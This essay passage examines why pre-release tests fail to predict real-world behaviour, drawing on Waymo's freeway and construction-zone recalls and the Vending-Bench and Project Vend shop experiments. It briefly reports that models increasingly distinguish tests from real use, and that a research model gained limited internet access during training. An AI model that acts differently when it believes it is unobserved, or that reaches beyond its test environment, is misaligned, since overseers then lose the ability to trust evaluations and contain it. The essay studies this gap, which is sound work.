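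Fox News reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three areas in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

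Waymo updated the software and began to return to freeways in late June. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state reported that three more cars had entered construction zones and another had tried to get round a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, the company issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

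Waymo's robotaxis had a different kind of trouble during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the cars were unable to drive without working traffic signals. Waymo explained more specifically that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and the blackout produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. If that is right, testing a single car at a single dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because the relevant feature was how many other cars were requesting confirmation at the same time.

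### What the recalls say about the gap

We cannot tell from this record whether the gap widened overall, because we do not know how many problems remained undiscovered. Each discovered surprise is evidence that a gap existed, but the gap narrowed if the repair worked.

Recalls per mile are a crude measure of how often the cars met surprises. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* lists earlier recalls over a towed truck, telephone poles, and gates and chains. Those three came before or around the time the fleet passed 100 million miles, in July 2025. Three more, for buses, floods and freeway construction, came in the next 171 million miles. Recalls became more frequent per month but somewhat less frequent per mile, though six are too few for either trend to mean much. It also isn't clear whether the November recall for closed lanes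 involved a new kind of surprise or the same kind as the June recall.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of driverless cars, counts the bus, flood and freeway problems as three cases in which Waymo tried a quick fix and further incidents followed. The dates in the freeway report support this. A repair that deals with closure signs in Phoenix doesn't necessarily deal with cones in San Francisco, and a designer who records both as "construction zones" may cross the entry off the list too early.

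The recalls are also compatible with the crash rates, because driving past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to a crash rate, even if it was dangerous. The crash comparisons also provide little evidence about freeways. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study left out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. It adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure.

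On this evidence, it seems doubtful that the gap *must* widen outside the sandbox when measured by loss per mile. The weaker claim, that designers will keep meeting problems their tests didn't reveal, looks very well supported. Most of the problems they met involved things any driver could have named in advance, but the designers had missed the right combination of them or lacked the right response.

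### A simulated shop and a real one

Software agents have a much shorter record, and few studies follow the same agent from simulated to real use. The closest pair of studies is about running a shop. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a formula determines how much customers buy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average. A person who tried the same task ended with $844.

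In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. At one point, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

Customers in the simulation responded to prices but couldn't argue about them. In the office, a customer's persuasiveness became a relevant feature, much as an agent's willingness to pay any price within its budget becomes relevant once sellers discover it. This supports the idea that other people's reactions widen the gap. The comparison between the simulation and the office is loose, though, because the models were different versions and the real shop sold a wider range of goods. The employees also knew they were dealing with an experiment,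 and some of them enjoyed testing it. In a second phase, newer models and better tools stopped most of the losses, so some of the gap could be closed.

Testers can make a simulation more realistic by building it from records of real use. Replaying the staff's messages to a new agent, for instance, would have made it deal with people asking for discounts. But such records contain only what people said to the previous agent, and customers may try something else with a more capable one.

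The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, similarly concludes that, for AI systems in general, results from tests before release don't reliably predict performance or risks in use. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. For those models, whether they are being tested is itself a relevant feature, and it necessarily changes on release.

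A test environment may also fail to stay separate from the outside world. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused training of its most capable models that September after a research model gained limited internet access.

### Judging that a test is similar enough

All these tests involve observing a system in one setting and projecting the result onto another, as the sociologist Trevor Pinch described in 1993. Testers therefore have to judge that the two settings are similar in the ways that matter. No two settings are identical, so there will always be differences the testers have decided to ignore or haven't noticed.

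More testing can support the judgment that a test environment resembles the real one, but engineers still have to make that judgment. If they doubt that a wet test track resembles a wet road, they can compare stopping distances on both. They then have to judge whether the stretch of road they used resembles other roads. At some point, they stop testing because the remaining differences seem unimportant.

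John Downer, another sociologist, applied this idea in 2011 to a 1988 accident in which a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the air safely, but many tiny cracks joined up instead. Downer argues that some accidents like this happen because reasonable engineering beliefs turn out to be false, and that more care alone would not have prevented them. Engineers learn from these accidents, and Downer expects them to become rarer as experience with a design accumulates, though a radically new design starts with less of that experience.

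The driverless cars' experience on surface streets was good evidence about further driving on surface streets but weaker evidence about freeways, and the company had to judge how much of it would carry over. The fleet has now driven almost 275 million miles, the failure-free distance in the earlier calculation about fatal crashes, but its software and territory have changed many times along the way. Someone also has to judge whether the system has stayed similar enough for all those miles to count as tests of the same system.

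Researchers who compare test results with real use also have to make such judgments. Teoh and colleagues had to decide which of 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and three people discussed the cases they disagreed on. In June 2025, the federal regulator raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes, so a simple count of reports would show an improvement after that date even if driving hadn't changed. Companies other than Waymo don't generally publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

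Surprises before release are even harder to count. A company that finds a fault in a simulator usually just fixes it, but the same fault on a public road may lead to a recall and a news story. This makes systems look more surprising after release than before. The bias can reverse if customers don't notice a problem or have no reason to report it, as when an agent reaches its goal by a route its designers didn't list.

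A company could get a better measurement by freezing its list of relevant features on the day of release. For each problem in service, somebody other than the designers would record whether the feature was missing from the list, was listed but misjudged, or mattered only in combination with another. They would need to classify problems from the last months of testing in the same way, and divide each count by the number of miles or tasks. Waymo's list, for example, would have included school buses but probably not a car that moves out of a stopped bus's way.
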